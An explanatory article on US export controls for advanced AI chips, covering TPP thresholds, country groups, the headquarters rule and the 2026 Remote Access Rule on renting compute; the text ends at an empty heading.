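# Sovereign AI Compute and US Export Controls on Advanced GPUs: How Trusted-Partner Status Shapes Access

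## Controlled chips and why most countries depend on US permission

Sovereign AI compute is AI computing capacity that a state can rely on and direct. It requires AI accelerators, the processors that train and run large models. US companies design nearly all of the leading accelerators, and the US government regulates where they may go, even if they are made in Asia and never enter the United States. Under rules set by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), some foreign buyers can receive accelerators without a license, some must apply for one, and some are unlikely to get one.

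The controls exist mainly to keep advanced computing out of China's reach. They also cover third countries because chips shipped to Malaysia or the Gulf can be sent on to China, and because Chinese companies can rent computing power from chips that stay where they are. "Trusted-partner status" is a general term for any arrangement that gives a country, a company or a data center easier access to the chips. US law has no single category of that name.

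### What an accelerator does

Most of a neural network's computation consists of multiplying large tables of numbers. Each of these multiplications breaks down into a huge number of multiply-accumulate steps, which multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total. An ordinary processor performs comparatively few of these steps at once, while an accelerator has thousands of arithmetic units that perform them in parallel. Those units sit idle when data arrives late, so the accelerator shares a package with stacks of very fast memory, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first designed for video games. Nvidia's H100, from 2022, is the usual standard of comparison.

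Large models need more than one chip. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, and a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills 1,000 gigabytes, so storing it alone takes thirteen H100s. Training takes far more. A run of 10^26 arithmetic operations, a scale that the largest models had reached by 2025, would occupy a single H100 for about 3,200 years at its peak 16-bit speed. A hundred thousand H100s working at perfect efficiency would finish in twelve days. Real clusters take longer because the chips have to keep exchanging partial results, so builders pack them into dense racks with fast links and treat the whole cluster as one machine. BIS's account of the AI Diffusion Rule, a January 2025 attempt at worldwide controls, also described large clusters as necessary to train the most advanced models, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License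 Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* (2025).

Answering a query with a finished model takes much less computing than training it, but a service with millions of users needs many copies of the model running at once, each spread over several chips. A state with a few hundred accelerators can run existing models for its ministries and universities but cannot train one that competes with the leading models.

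### Where the chips come from

Nvidia, a California company, designs most of the accelerators the world buys. Its main rivals, AMD and Google, are also American. All three have their leading chips made by contract manufacturers called foundries, mainly TSMC, whose most advanced plants are mostly in Taiwan.

A country could in principle avoid US controls by making its own advanced chips, but the tools for doing so are also largely American. Chip designers rely on software from US firms such as Cadence, and fabrication plants rely on machines from US firms such as Applied Materials. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2025) judged that exceeding its control thresholds is "extremely challenging without the use of U.S. technology, software, and tools." BIS has an interest in that conclusion, but the small number of companies worldwide that have exceeded the thresholds supports it.

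The other alternative is to buy Chinese accelerators, but US law can apply to those buyers too. Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* (2025) summarizes guidance that BIS issued in May 2025 on certain advanced chips made in China. The guidance rests on General Prohibition 10, which forbids anyone to buy, use, store or service an item that falls under US export rules while knowing that someone has broken those rules in supplying it. A data center in a third country may therefore be breaking US law if it installs a Chinese chip that was made on US-designed equipment without the necessary license.

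### Measuring a chip: total processing performance

BIS needs a number that separates an H100 from a laptop processor, and the one it uses is total processing performance, or TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) contains the definition:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulates, in trillions per second. The formula includes a factor of 2 because datasheets conventionally count a multiply-accumulate as two operations. The bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied, so the same rate counts for more at 16 bits than at 8.

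The H100's datasheet speed for 16-bit numbers is 989.5 trillion operations per second, or 494.75 trillion multiply-accumulates per second, so its TPP is 2 × 494.75 × 16 = 15,832. At 8 bits the chip runs twice as fast on numbers half as long, so its TPP is again 15,832. At 32 bits it is only about 2,100. The highest value counts. Nvidia also advertises a 16-bit speed twice as high, which assumes that half the numbers are zeros and that the chip can skip them, but BIS counts only dense arithmetic, in which no numbers are skipped.

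For newer hardware, lawyers writing in the National Law Review (2026) worked out ballpark figures from the manufacturers' performance claims (BIS itself publishes no such table):

| Hardware | Approximate TPP | Compared with one H100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 1 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 1 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 1.3 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 2.3 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 3.4 |
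| Nvidia GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 246 |

The B200 and B300 belong to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The last row shows an aggregate TPP, the sum of the TPP of all covered chips in a group, which here is 72 × 54,000. BIS uses aggregate TPP when it limits the amount of computing power rather than the type of chip.

TPP is a crude measure because it leaves out memory. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, although its memory is larger and faster and it runs large models noticeably better. BIS has partly acknowledged this by including a memory limit in its January 2026 policy on sales to China, which covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

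### The thresholds, and why density matters

Every item that BIS controls by type has a classification number. In 3A090, the 3 stands for electronics and the A for physical goods, as opposed to software or know-how. This entry covers accelerator chips of any design, including Google's tensor processing units and chips that companies design for their own use. 4A090 is the matching entry for computers that contain these chips, so a server with even one H100 is controlled. "Covered chip" is the usual shorthand for anything in either entry.

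3A090 has two main paragraphs, .a for the most powerful chips and .b for the next band down. A chip falls under a paragraph if it meets either row of tests.

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

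Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic silicon in square millimeters, counting only silicon made with three-dimensional transistors. The H100's die measures 814 square millimeters, so its performance density is about 19. Its TPP and performance density are both more than three times their control thresholds.

The density test closes an obvious loophole. Suppose a designer cut an H100 into eight small chips of about 1,980 TPP each. Every piece would sit far below 4,800, and a buyer could wire eight of them together. But cutting up a chip does not change its density. Each piece would still have a density of 19, and the second row would catch it. The designer would have to cut the H100 into ten pieces to get each one under 1,600 TPP, and the buyer would then need ten times as many chips, each with its own memory and network connections. Some loophole survives, then,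 at a price. (The figure 5.92 looks arbitrary, but 4,800 divided by 5.92 is about 811 square millimeters, close to the largest die that current equipment can print. It is roughly the density of a chip that just reaches 4,800 at full size.)

BIS adopted this test to fix a flaw in its original rule. That rule, issued in October 2022, combined processing performance with the speed of a chip's connections to other chips, and Nvidia responded with the H800, an H100 with slower connections, for Chinese customers. BIS said it then learned that chips outside the rule could provide nearly comparable capability for training AI models. The October 2023 rule replaced the connection-speed test with a density test to stop buyers from "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips," as quoted in Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing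 The Restrictions* (2023).

Neither paragraph applies to chips, such as those for gaming, that their makers do not design or market for data centers, unless their TPP is 4,800 or higher. A few top gaming cards reach that threshold. A third paragraph, 3A090.c, covers high-bandwidth memory sold separately.

### The rules that decide who may buy

BIS writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The regulations cover shipments out of the United States, "reexports" from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. BIS can therefore regulate a Malaysian company's resale of a US-controlled server to a buyer in Kuala Lumpur.

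Whether a shipment needs a license depends on the item's classification, the destination, the recipient and the intended use. BIS keeps a blacklist of recipients, the Entity List, and restricts some uses, such as work on certain supercomputers, no matter who the user is.

US export controls on a destination depend heavily on its country group. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) publishes the current list in *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*. Group A holds countries that cooperate with the United States on export control. Columns A:1 to A:4 track membership of international arrangements, such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, while BIS itself chooses the countries in A:5 and A:6. A:5, among the most favored, includes most of Western Europe, Japan, South Korea and Australia. Israel, Singapore and Taiwan are in A:6. Group D holds countries of concern, sorted by the type of concern: D:1 for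 national security, D:4 for missile technology and D:5 for a US arms embargo. D:5 contains China, Russia, Iran and nineteen others. The State Department decides which countries are under embargo, and BIS copies its list. Saudi Arabia and Qatar are in D:4, though some people think of them as US partners.

A country can be in several groups at once. Israel, for example, is in both D:4 and A:6. A D:1 or D:4 listing normally brings a license requirement for covered chips, but BIS exempts countries that are also in A:5 or A:6. A country's group therefore strongly affects its access to these chips, and BIS can move a country by publishing a rule, as it did for the United Arab Emirates in July 2026. However, a footnote limits one of the main benefits of A:5 there to entities that BIS has approved by name.

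That benefit is a license exception. It is a standing permission to ship items that require a license without applying for one, provided the exporter meets the stated conditions. The Export Compliance Training Institute's *Understanding the Difference Between the Various Country Lists in the EAR* explains that the country groups are used primarily to determine whether an exception may apply. The exception at stake in the Emirates is Strategic Trade Authorization (STA).

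Some license exceptions have stricter conditions than others. Exception NAC, for Notified Advanced Computing, dates from the October 2023 rule and covered the less powerful data center chips in 3A090.b and the top gaming cards, but not the H100. An exporter using it for China had to notify BIS and wait 25 days for an answer. In April 2024 BIS created a second exception, ACA, which let exporters send the same chips to D:1 and D:4 countries without notice, as Mondaq's *China Semiconductor Export Regulations, Episode V* (2024) describes.

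Exceptions are also easy to lose. In January 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule created three for covered chips, covering general artificial intelligence work, small quantities and manufacturing. The Remote Access Rule of November 2026 deleted the general and small-quantity exceptions but kept the manufacturing one, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). BIS can withdraw an exception for everyone at once, so an importer that plans a data center around one can lose it without having done anything wrong.

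### How US law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

The EAR matter much more to the rest of the world because BIS can apply them to foreign-made goods as well as US exports. It has two ways of doing so.

The older test places an entire foreign product under the EAR if controlled US parts make up more than a set share of its value. That share is 25 percent for most destinations and 10 percent for Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria, according to *Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR) Explained* (Hamamoto, 2026), a guide for Japanese exporters. A manufacturer can escape this test by using fewer US parts.

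The foreign direct product rule has no percentage, and it works on the production process. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* contain a version specifically for advanced computing. It brings a foreign-made chip under the EAR if the chip's performance puts it in 3A090 and if either of two things is true about its origin:

- The chip is the direct product of specified US technology or software, such as controlled chip-design software.
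- The chip comes from a plant that is itself a direct product of such technology, or from a plant with a major component that is. Equipment essential to production counts as a major component, and so does testing equipment.

In the second case, a machine built outside the United States, such as in Japan, counts if its maker built it directly from the specified US technology. A chip can therefore be subject to US law even if it contains no US parts and never crosses a US border.

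Nvidia designs the H100 with US software, and TSMC fabricates it in Taiwan on lines that include US machines, so the chip meets both tests, though either would bring it under the EAR. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) states that the chip stays under the EAR after it is built into a foreign-made server. A Taiwanese firm that builds H100s into servers and ships them directly to a data center in Riyadh therefore needs to check the US rules for Saudi Arabia, just as an exporter in Texas would.

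An item subject to the EAR does not always need a license to ship. An identical server sent to Germany for a German company would fall under the same rule and could normally ship without a license. But BIS decides where to require licenses, and any change would apply to shipments from a Taiwanese factory as quickly as to those from an American one.

The controls reached their present form in these steps:

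- October 7, 2022: The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) introduces the license requirement for high-performance chips going to China, along with the advanced computing version of the foreign direct product rule.
- November 17, 2023: The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), issued that October, takes effect. It adds performance density, extends the license requirement to D:1 and D:4 countries, and creates the headquarters rule for companies based in, or ultimately owned from, Macau or a D:5 country.
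- December 2, 2024: BIS brings high-bandwidth memory under control and adds foreign direct product rules for chipmaking equipment, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024).
- January 13, 2025: The Bureau of Industry and Security files the AI Diffusion Rule, with a worldwide license requirement and country tiers.
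- January 16, 2025: BIS makes foundries presume that certain advanced chips fall under 3A090.a unless they can show otherwise.
- May 13, 2025: BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. The earlier chip controls stay in place.
- January 13, 2026: BIS moves license applications for H200-class chips going to China to case-by-case review, as its Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates* (2026) page records.
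- May 31, 2026: BIS confirms that the headquarters rule applies worldwide, in guidance that Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau* (2026) analyzes.
- July 14, 2026: The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) publishes the UAE Rule, which moves the Emirates to group A:5.
- November 19, 2026: The Remote Access Rule takes effect. It controls computing power sold to companies from D:5 countries and Macau, adds license requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule.

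## When a shipment needs a license

Two tests decide whether most shipments of covered chips need a license, and a supplier needs one if either test requires it. The destination test depends on the country where the chips are going. The headquarters rule depends on where the company receiving them, or its parent, is headquartered. Neither test requires a license for a Japanese bank buying H100s, but the headquarters rule requires one for a data center in Japan whose parent company is in Shenzhen.

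Other controls also apply, including the Entity List and, since November 2026, a separate requirement for data centers that sell large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

### The destination test

A supplier needs a license to send covered chips to any country in group D:1, D:4 or D:5, unless the country is also in A:5 or A:6. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced this formula in its October 2023 rule, and Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) listed the 45 places it then covered, including Macau. Applying the formula to the current BIS country table also gives 45, because the United Arab Emirates has left the list and Nicaragua has joined it.

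The Remote Access Rule recently put the strongest chips, classified as 3A090.a, back under the country-group formula, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. The AI Diffusion Rule had replaced that formula with a worldwide license requirement, which BIS chose not to enforce but left in the regulations. eCFR's *Regional stability*, the government's online text of the relevant section as of June 2026, therefore still has the worldwide requirement for 3A090.a chips next to the narrower formula for the weaker 3A090.b chips, and read literally, it required a license to send an H100 to Paris.

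The formula alone would now exempt all of the United Arab Emirates from the license requirement, because the country moved from Country Group D:4 to A:5 in July 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security therefore kept a separate license requirement for the Emirates, with an exception for government agencies and for companies on an approved list.

On November 19, 2026, BIS extended the license requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, citing the risk of diversion. None of them is in group D. Singapore is in A:6, but an A:6 listing cancels only a requirement that comes from group D, and BIS imposed this one on Singapore by name.

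| Destination | License needed for covered chips? |
| --- | --- |
| In D:1, D:4 or D:5 and not in A:5 or A:6 (China, Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Vietnam and others) | Yes |
| United Arab Emirates | Yes, except for government agencies and approved companies |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | Yes, except for US-headquartered recipients whose supplier files monthly reports |
| Everywhere else (France, India, Israel, Kenya and others) | No, unless the headquarters rule applies |

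The last row could shrink quickly. Under the Remote Access Rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce can designate more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. The interim rule is already in full force, but BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027, and may revise it.

### How the five-country requirement works

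The requirement covers shipments to the five countries and transfers within them. It does not apply if the recipient or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in the United States and the supplier reports the transaction to BIS.

According to the National Law Review, the reports must list the parties and their ultimate parents; the final destination and any additional end users; the chip's classification, product name, stock number and TPP; the quantity; and the date. A report is due on the first business day of the following month, so a supplier that delivers servers to a US company in Bangkok on December 10, 2026 has to report them by Monday, January 4. The US company doesn't have to wait for a license, but BIS still learns what was shipped and where. The exemption depends on the supplier filing these reports.

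Everyone else in the five countries has to apply for a license, and BIS reviews each application case by case. It considers the effect on US national security and foreign policy, how effective the country's own export controls are, and how well the country coordinates with BIS on enforcement. A Malaysian company has little control over the last two, which depend on its government. Most license exceptions are unavailable, though the one for manufacturing still applies.

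According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), BIS lets chips that were already in transit when the rule came out arrive on the old terms if delivery is complete by December 19, 2026, 30 days after publication.

### The headquarters rule and the gap of 2025

A supplier needs a license to send covered chips anywhere outside the United States if the recipient, or its ultimate parent company, has its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country. Without this rule, a Chinese company could easily get around the destination test by setting up a subsidiary in a country where no license is required and buying its chips there.

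The rule took effect in November 2023. Fourteen months later, the AI Diffusion Rule kept its requirement for the weaker 3A090.b chips in place but merged its requirement for 3A090.a chips into a new worldwide license requirement. This made little difference at the time, because the worldwide requirement also covered Chinese subsidiaries.

In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule's new requirements. The headquarters rule for the strongest chips now existed only in a provision that BIS would not enforce, while the rule for weaker chips was still clearly in force. According to CM Trade Law (2026), a blog by Crowell & Moring's trade lawyers, exporters were unsure whether BIS had suspended the older requirement along with the new one. The doubt concerned countries outside the group D formula, such as Malaysia, Singapore and Japan. A Chinese subsidiary in Vietnam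 or Saudi Arabia needed a license throughout because of its location.

BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (May 31, 2026) confirms that suppliers need a license to sell to subsidiaries of Chinese companies wherever those subsidiaries are. BIS reasoned that its promise of non-enforcement covered only what the AI Diffusion Rule added, and the headquarters rule was older. That is a fair reading of the promise, but an exporter could not have worked out the requirement from the regulation, because its provision for 3A090.a chips did not distinguish a Chinese subsidiary in Malaysia from a Malaysian company.

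Nobody has published a reliable count of the chips that Chinese companies bought this way. *The U.S. is closing a loophole* (Tolomia, 2026) cites a Reuters report in which one unnamed source in the chip supply chain put the number in the hundreds of thousands. That would be a lot of computing power, since 200,000 of Nvidia's B200s have the TPP of about 450,000 H100s. However, outsiders cannot check how the source arrived at the figure. Reuters also saw an undated, unsigned paper circulating in Washington with the warning that "the floodgates have quietly opened."

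An Nvidia official, however, told Reuters that the guidance changed nothing for the company, because the Commerce Department had already informed it of the requirement by letter. If so, Nvidia itself had no gap to use. The two accounts are compatible, since Nvidia's chips often reach customers through server makers and resellers, which may not have received such a letter. AMD did not answer Reuters's questions.

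BIS told legitimate data center operators that, "until further notice," the guidance did not require them to stop using, storing or servicing hardware they already had.

The Remote Access Rule then widened the meaning of the headquarters rule, which requires a license for chips "for an entity" headquartered in China. Many companies took that to mean chips delivered to such an entity. According to Holland & Knight, BIS now maintains that "for" has always also covered chips that a Chinese company pays for, directly or indirectly, but someone else receives, and chips in a data center where a Chinese company is the exclusive or primary remote user, with more than half of the computing power. BIS advised companies that had broken the rule under this reading to report themselves.

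Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments "contestable." One of those claims is that renting out most of a data center to a Chinese company has needed a license since 2023, which makes it odd that BIS had to write a new rule about remote access. BIS can reply that the new rule covers more, because it depends on the amount of computing power and applies even if the Chinese customer uses a small share of the site. Either way, a Malaysian operator with a Chinese anchor tenant is in an awkward position, since it may have built its business on the narrower reading of the earlier rules.

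### Applying the tests to particular buyers

A supplier needs no license to ship to a French company's data center in France, because France is in A:5 and in none of the D groups, and the company has no Chinese parent. The supplier would need a license if the same company bought the chips for a site in Malaysia, because the destination test depends on where the chips go and the exemption there covers only US companies. If a Chinese group bought the French company, the supplier would need a license even for the site in France.

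Like the French buyer, an Indian buyer needs no license because its country is in none of the D groups. India is also in A:5, but the exemption doesn't depend on that listing, since an ordinary local buyer in Kenya, which is in neither group A nor group D, doesn't need a license either. The A:5 listing matters for other things, including the treatment of Indian chip designers.

Israel's D:4 listing would normally require a license, but its A:6 listing cancels that requirement, so an Israeli company with no Chinese parent can buy covered chips without a license. Israel is the only country on the current table for which the A:6 exclusion changes the result. If BIS removed Israel from A:6, Israeli buyers would need licenses, as Saudi buyers do.

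A Saudi buyer needs a license because Saudi Arabia is in D:4 and in neither A:5 nor A:6. A US cloud company building in Riyadh also needs a license or some other authorization from BIS, although it could send the same servers to Malaysia without one. However, A&O Shearman reports that BIS reviews applications for D:1 and D:4 countries with a presumption of approval, which applications for Singapore and Malaysia do not get. So a Saudi applicant starts from a better position than a Singaporean one, even though Singapore is in the more favored country group.

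Ownership can determine whether a shipment needs a license. Suppose a Malaysian operator and a US cloud company each take a hall in the same data center in Johor, the Malaysian state across the water from Singapore, and each orders 1,000 B200s. Neither has a Chinese parent, so the headquarters rule does not apply. Malaysia is one of the five countries, so the Malaysian operator's supplier has to apply for a license and wait. The US company's supplier can ship at once and report the sale the next month. The chips would be equally easy to steal from either hall, but BIS is relying on the US company being easier to supervise and punish.

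If the US company later sells its servers to the Malaysian operator in the next hall, the sale is a transfer within Malaysia and needs a license. It is less clear whether a license is needed if the Malaysian operator buys the servers and leases all of them to the US company. The National Law Review describes the exemption as covering a US "ultimate consignee or end user," so the operator could argue that its American tenant is the end user. If a supplier accepted that argument and it was wrong, the supplier would have shipped without a required license, so it would be wise to ask BIS first.

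A US company can now add accelerators in Malaysia more easily than the Malaysian government can, which is a strange result for a country that wants sovereign AI compute.

A Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese firm needs a license under both tests, because Singapore is on the list of five and the parent is headquartered in China. Before November 19 only the headquarters rule applied, which is why the 2025 gap mattered so much there. Ordering through a sister company in Tokyo would avoid the destination requirement but not the headquarters rule. The supplier's chance of getting a license depends on the chip. When the customer has a Chinese headquarters, BIS reviews applications for certain lower-performance chips case by case and applies a presumption of denial to the rest.

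### Chips that other countries design

Some countries and companies hope to depend less on Nvidia by designing their own accelerators. Most still need a foundry such as TSMC to make the chips, and the foreign direct product rule brings those chips under US law. BIS treats this kind of production separately because a front company can order advanced chips for a Chinese firm that could not order them itself.

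In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced a presumption that certain advanced logic chips are 3A090.a data center chips. BIS presented it as help with due diligence for foundries and the companies that package and test chips. The presumption can be overcome if the foundry or packager attests to characteristics of the finished chip that show it is less powerful, or if the designer is a company that BIS trusts.

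A trusted designer is either "approved" or "authorized." Approved designers have applied to BIS and passed its vetting. Authorized status is a temporary substitute, open only to designers headquartered in Taiwan or a Country Group A:1 or A:5 country. BIS (2026) extended the deadline for approval applications to December 31, 2026, and applicants may count as authorized for another 180 days after that date. A French or Indian chip designer that has not applied by the deadline therefore stands to lose its authorized status.

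For a year and a half, the presumption had a gap. It determined how a foundry had to classify a chip, but classification matters only if a rule requires a license for that class of chip. BIS was not enforcing the worldwide license requirement, so a foundry could accept that a chip was 3A090.a and still send it without a license to a design company in Singapore. The headquarters rule applied if the company was Chinese-owned, but front companies are set up to hide their ownership. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, pointed out this problem on the day BIS issued its May 2026 guidance. Tolomia reports that he argued foundries no longer had to check with special care whether their customers were Chinese shell companies, and that the guidance had not fixed this.

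Under the Remote Access Rule, a foundry or packager now needs a license to ship a 3A090.a chip made on an advanced production line for a designer that is neither approved nor authorized, whatever the destination. BIS also narrowed the use of attestations for designers that are located, or have an ultimate parent, in a D:1, D:4 or D:5 country or one of the five newly controlled countries. Foundries have to check the designer's location and its ultimate parent's location separately.

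This puts Israeli designers in a much worse position than Israeli buyers. An Israeli startup might design an accelerator, have TSMC make it and want the chips delivered to Tel Aviv. Israel is in A:6, so the startup meets the destination test, and it has no Chinese parent. TSMC still needs a license to ship the chips unless BIS has approved the startup as a designer. The startup cannot be "authorized," because Israel is in neither A:1 nor A:5. Holland & Knight expected Israeli designers without approval to face immediate disruption.

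Attestations may not help Israeli chip designers either. The National Law Review describes the limits as applying to designers from D:4 countries and mentions no exclusion for countries that are also in A:6. If BIS applies the rule that way, Israel's D:4 listing would count against its chip designers, even though it makes no difference for Israeli chip buyers. The rule could also affect Israeli companies that do not make accelerators, such as a designer of advanced car processors, if their foundry can no longer use an attestation to show that the chip is not for data centers.

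Shibolet's *Quarterly Update* (2026), a newsletter from an Israeli law firm, told clients about the approval process's December 31 deadline months before the November rule. Meeting that deadline is not enough for Israeli designers, who must also wait for BIS to approve them or for their foundry to get a license. By contrast, a French designer whose application is pending can keep working as an authorized designer for 180 days.

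## Renting computing power across borders

The destination test and the headquarters rule apply when someone ships a chip or passes it on, but a company that rents computing power receives no chip. Suppose a Shenzhen company rents H100s in a Malaysian data center. It uploads its code and training data, runs the job there, and downloads the result, which may be a finished AI model. For years, Chinese companies could use this kind of remote access on the widespread understanding that US law allowed it.

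### Why renting was outside the rules

The EAR regulate goods, software and technical know-how, and a customer who rents computing power receives none of these. In an advisory opinion answering a company's October 2008 question, BIS (2009) said that the EAR do not apply to the sale of computational capacity because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user" (quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). BIS (2014) took the same position on software that customers use online without downloading it.

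Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) points out that these opinions answered particular questions and were never a full set of rules for the cloud. The 2009 question was about customers who store data or run set programs, which is very different from training a large AI model. But BIS left the opinions in effect when it began restricting AI chips in 2022, and the restrictions made the opinions far more valuable, because a Chinese company that could not buy an H100 could look for one to rent.

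Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became four of the ten largest importers of advanced US chips, according to National Law Review, which attributes much of the rise to data centers built to sell computing power into China. Some of the chips were probably smuggled to China instead, but import figures don't show how many. The AI Diffusion Rule would have limited the rental business, but BIS never enforced it.

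### The new license requirement

BIS's Remote Access Rule added section 744.24 to the EAR. Under this section, a supplier needs a license to export, reexport or transfer covered chips if it knows they are going to a data center that provides, or will provide, access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP "to or for" a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. No license exceptions apply unless BIS says otherwise. BIS reviews applications case by case, which is more lenient than the presumption of denial for most direct sales to Chinese companies, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes.

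The requirement in section 744.24 applies to data centers anywhere outside the United States, including those run by US cloud companies. It doesn't cover chips in a data center in Virginia, because nobody has exported them. A Chinese company can therefore rent a thousand H100s in Virginia without triggering the requirement, but renting the same number in Japan would trigger it.

(BIS writes "Super Intelligence" in this rule wherever it used to write "artificial intelligence," because of an executive order on terminology. The chips are the same ones.)

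#### How much hardware crosses the line

BIS did not translate the threshold into hardware, so the National Law Review's lawyers did:

| Hardware | Fewest units over the line | Their aggregate TPP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 758 | 12,000,656 |
| AMD MI325X | 574 | 12,007,506 |
| Nvidia B200 | 334 | 12,024,000 |
| Nvidia B300 | 223 | 12,042,000 |
| Nvidia GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 B200s | 5 racks | 12,960,000 |
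| Nvidia GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 B300s | 4 racks | 15,552,000 |

Four GB300 racks are not much hardware. They fit in a corner of a data center hall and draw roughly half a megawatt, while BIS's May 2025 guidance told exporters to look closely at sites above 10 megawatts. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let each customer receive 26,900,000 TPP a year without a license, more than twice the new figure, though its figure covered shipments and the new one covers access.

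A Chinese client that stays just under the limit, with 757 H100s, can still train large models, though not the largest. A training run of 10^26 operations would take those chips more than four years at peak speed. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported that the final training run of its V3 model in late 2024 took about 2.8 million GPU-hours on H800s, which compute as fast as H100s. That run would take about five months on 757 H100s.

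TPP is a rate, and the threshold doesn't depend on how long a client uses the chips. A client that rents 800 H100s for one weekend has access to more than 12,000,000 TPP, but one that runs 700 of them continuously for two years stays below that level.

It is also unclear whether an operator must add together the computing power used by all its Chinese clients. In the rule's explanatory preamble, BIS refers to compute supplied to "companies" in one place and to "an entity" in another. WilmerHale describes a total for all the covered companies at a site, while Katten advises operators to track the computing power allocated to each customer group. If three unrelated Chinese clients each rent 300 H100s from an operator, they use about 14.2 million TPP together. The operator is over the threshold if BIS adds them up and well under it if BIS counts each client separately. This seems worth raising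 in the comment period.

#### Linked data centers

BIS counts a client's access to chips across "linked data centers," which are sites whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator therefore cannot stay under the threshold by splitting a client's chips between such sites, even if their only link is digital. For example, two sites with 400 H100s each for the same client count as 800 if the operator runs them as a pool.

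The definition does not cover unrelated operators. A Chinese company could apparently rent 700 H100s from each of five independent providers without any provider exceeding the threshold. The five separate clusters would be fine for answering users' queries but poor for training one large model.

#### "To or for" a covered company

The word "for" extends the requirement beyond the customer named in the contract. According to Holland & Knight, BIS explains in the preamble that the requirement also applies where the supplier has reason to know that the data center's non-Chinese customer is training models for a Chinese company, taking part in such training, or providing models to one. This clearly covers a Singapore startup that rents 1,000 H100s to build a model on commission for a Beijing bank. It is less clear whether the requirement covers a French company that trains its own model in Sweden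 and later sells it to the same bank. On a literal reading, the French company's data center is also providing compute "for" the bank, which would make chip suppliers in Europe responsible for knowing who buys French software.

BIS also wants to stop Chinese companies from avoiding the rule through spinoffs and restructurings, so it expects checks on who directly or indirectly controls a customer, as well as who owns it. For example, a firm with a Singapore address warrants closer review if a minority Chinese shareholder appoints its board.

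#### Knowing the customer's customers

The supplier needs a license only if it has "knowledge" of a prohibited use, which under the EAR includes awareness that such a use is highly probable. A note to section 744.24 says that to show it lacked knowledge, a supplier must obtain information about the data center's own customer checks and be able to produce it for BIS. If the data center refuses or cannot provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a prohibited use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

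This lets BIS extend its controls to foreign data centers that it could not inspect itself. A server maker in Taiwan has little interest in who rents GPUs in Osaka, but it now has to find out or risk a violation. Following the rule is easier for a large cloud company, which already has a compliance department, than for a small operator that sells through brokers and may not know who its end users are.

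According to National Law Review, suppliers that ship without a license must also tell the recipient in writing that a later change to a restricted use will need BIS authorization, and that the recipient has to follow BIS's guidance on checking customers. An operator that gets this notice will find it hard to claim ignorance.

#### Recommender systems

The requirement does not apply to computing power used exclusively for a "commercial recommender system," which ranks, filters or suggests products or content to users. Chinese retailers and video apps run such systems on a large scale, and BIS judged that these systems do not pose the same national security threat. The supplier must report the customer, the aggregate TPP and the checks it made.

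The word "exclusively" makes the exemption narrow. A cluster that picks videos for an app's users by day and writes advertising copy for the app at night does not qualify, because the exemption excludes any system that generates new content. Outsiders cannot easily check this, since both jobs run on the same chips and the client controls the software.

Katten also found that the rule conflicts with its preamble. The rule exempts these systems, but BIS says in the preamble that operators already serving them will need a license after 90 days. Katten recommends confirming that the exemption is available before relying on it.

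#### The deadline for existing services

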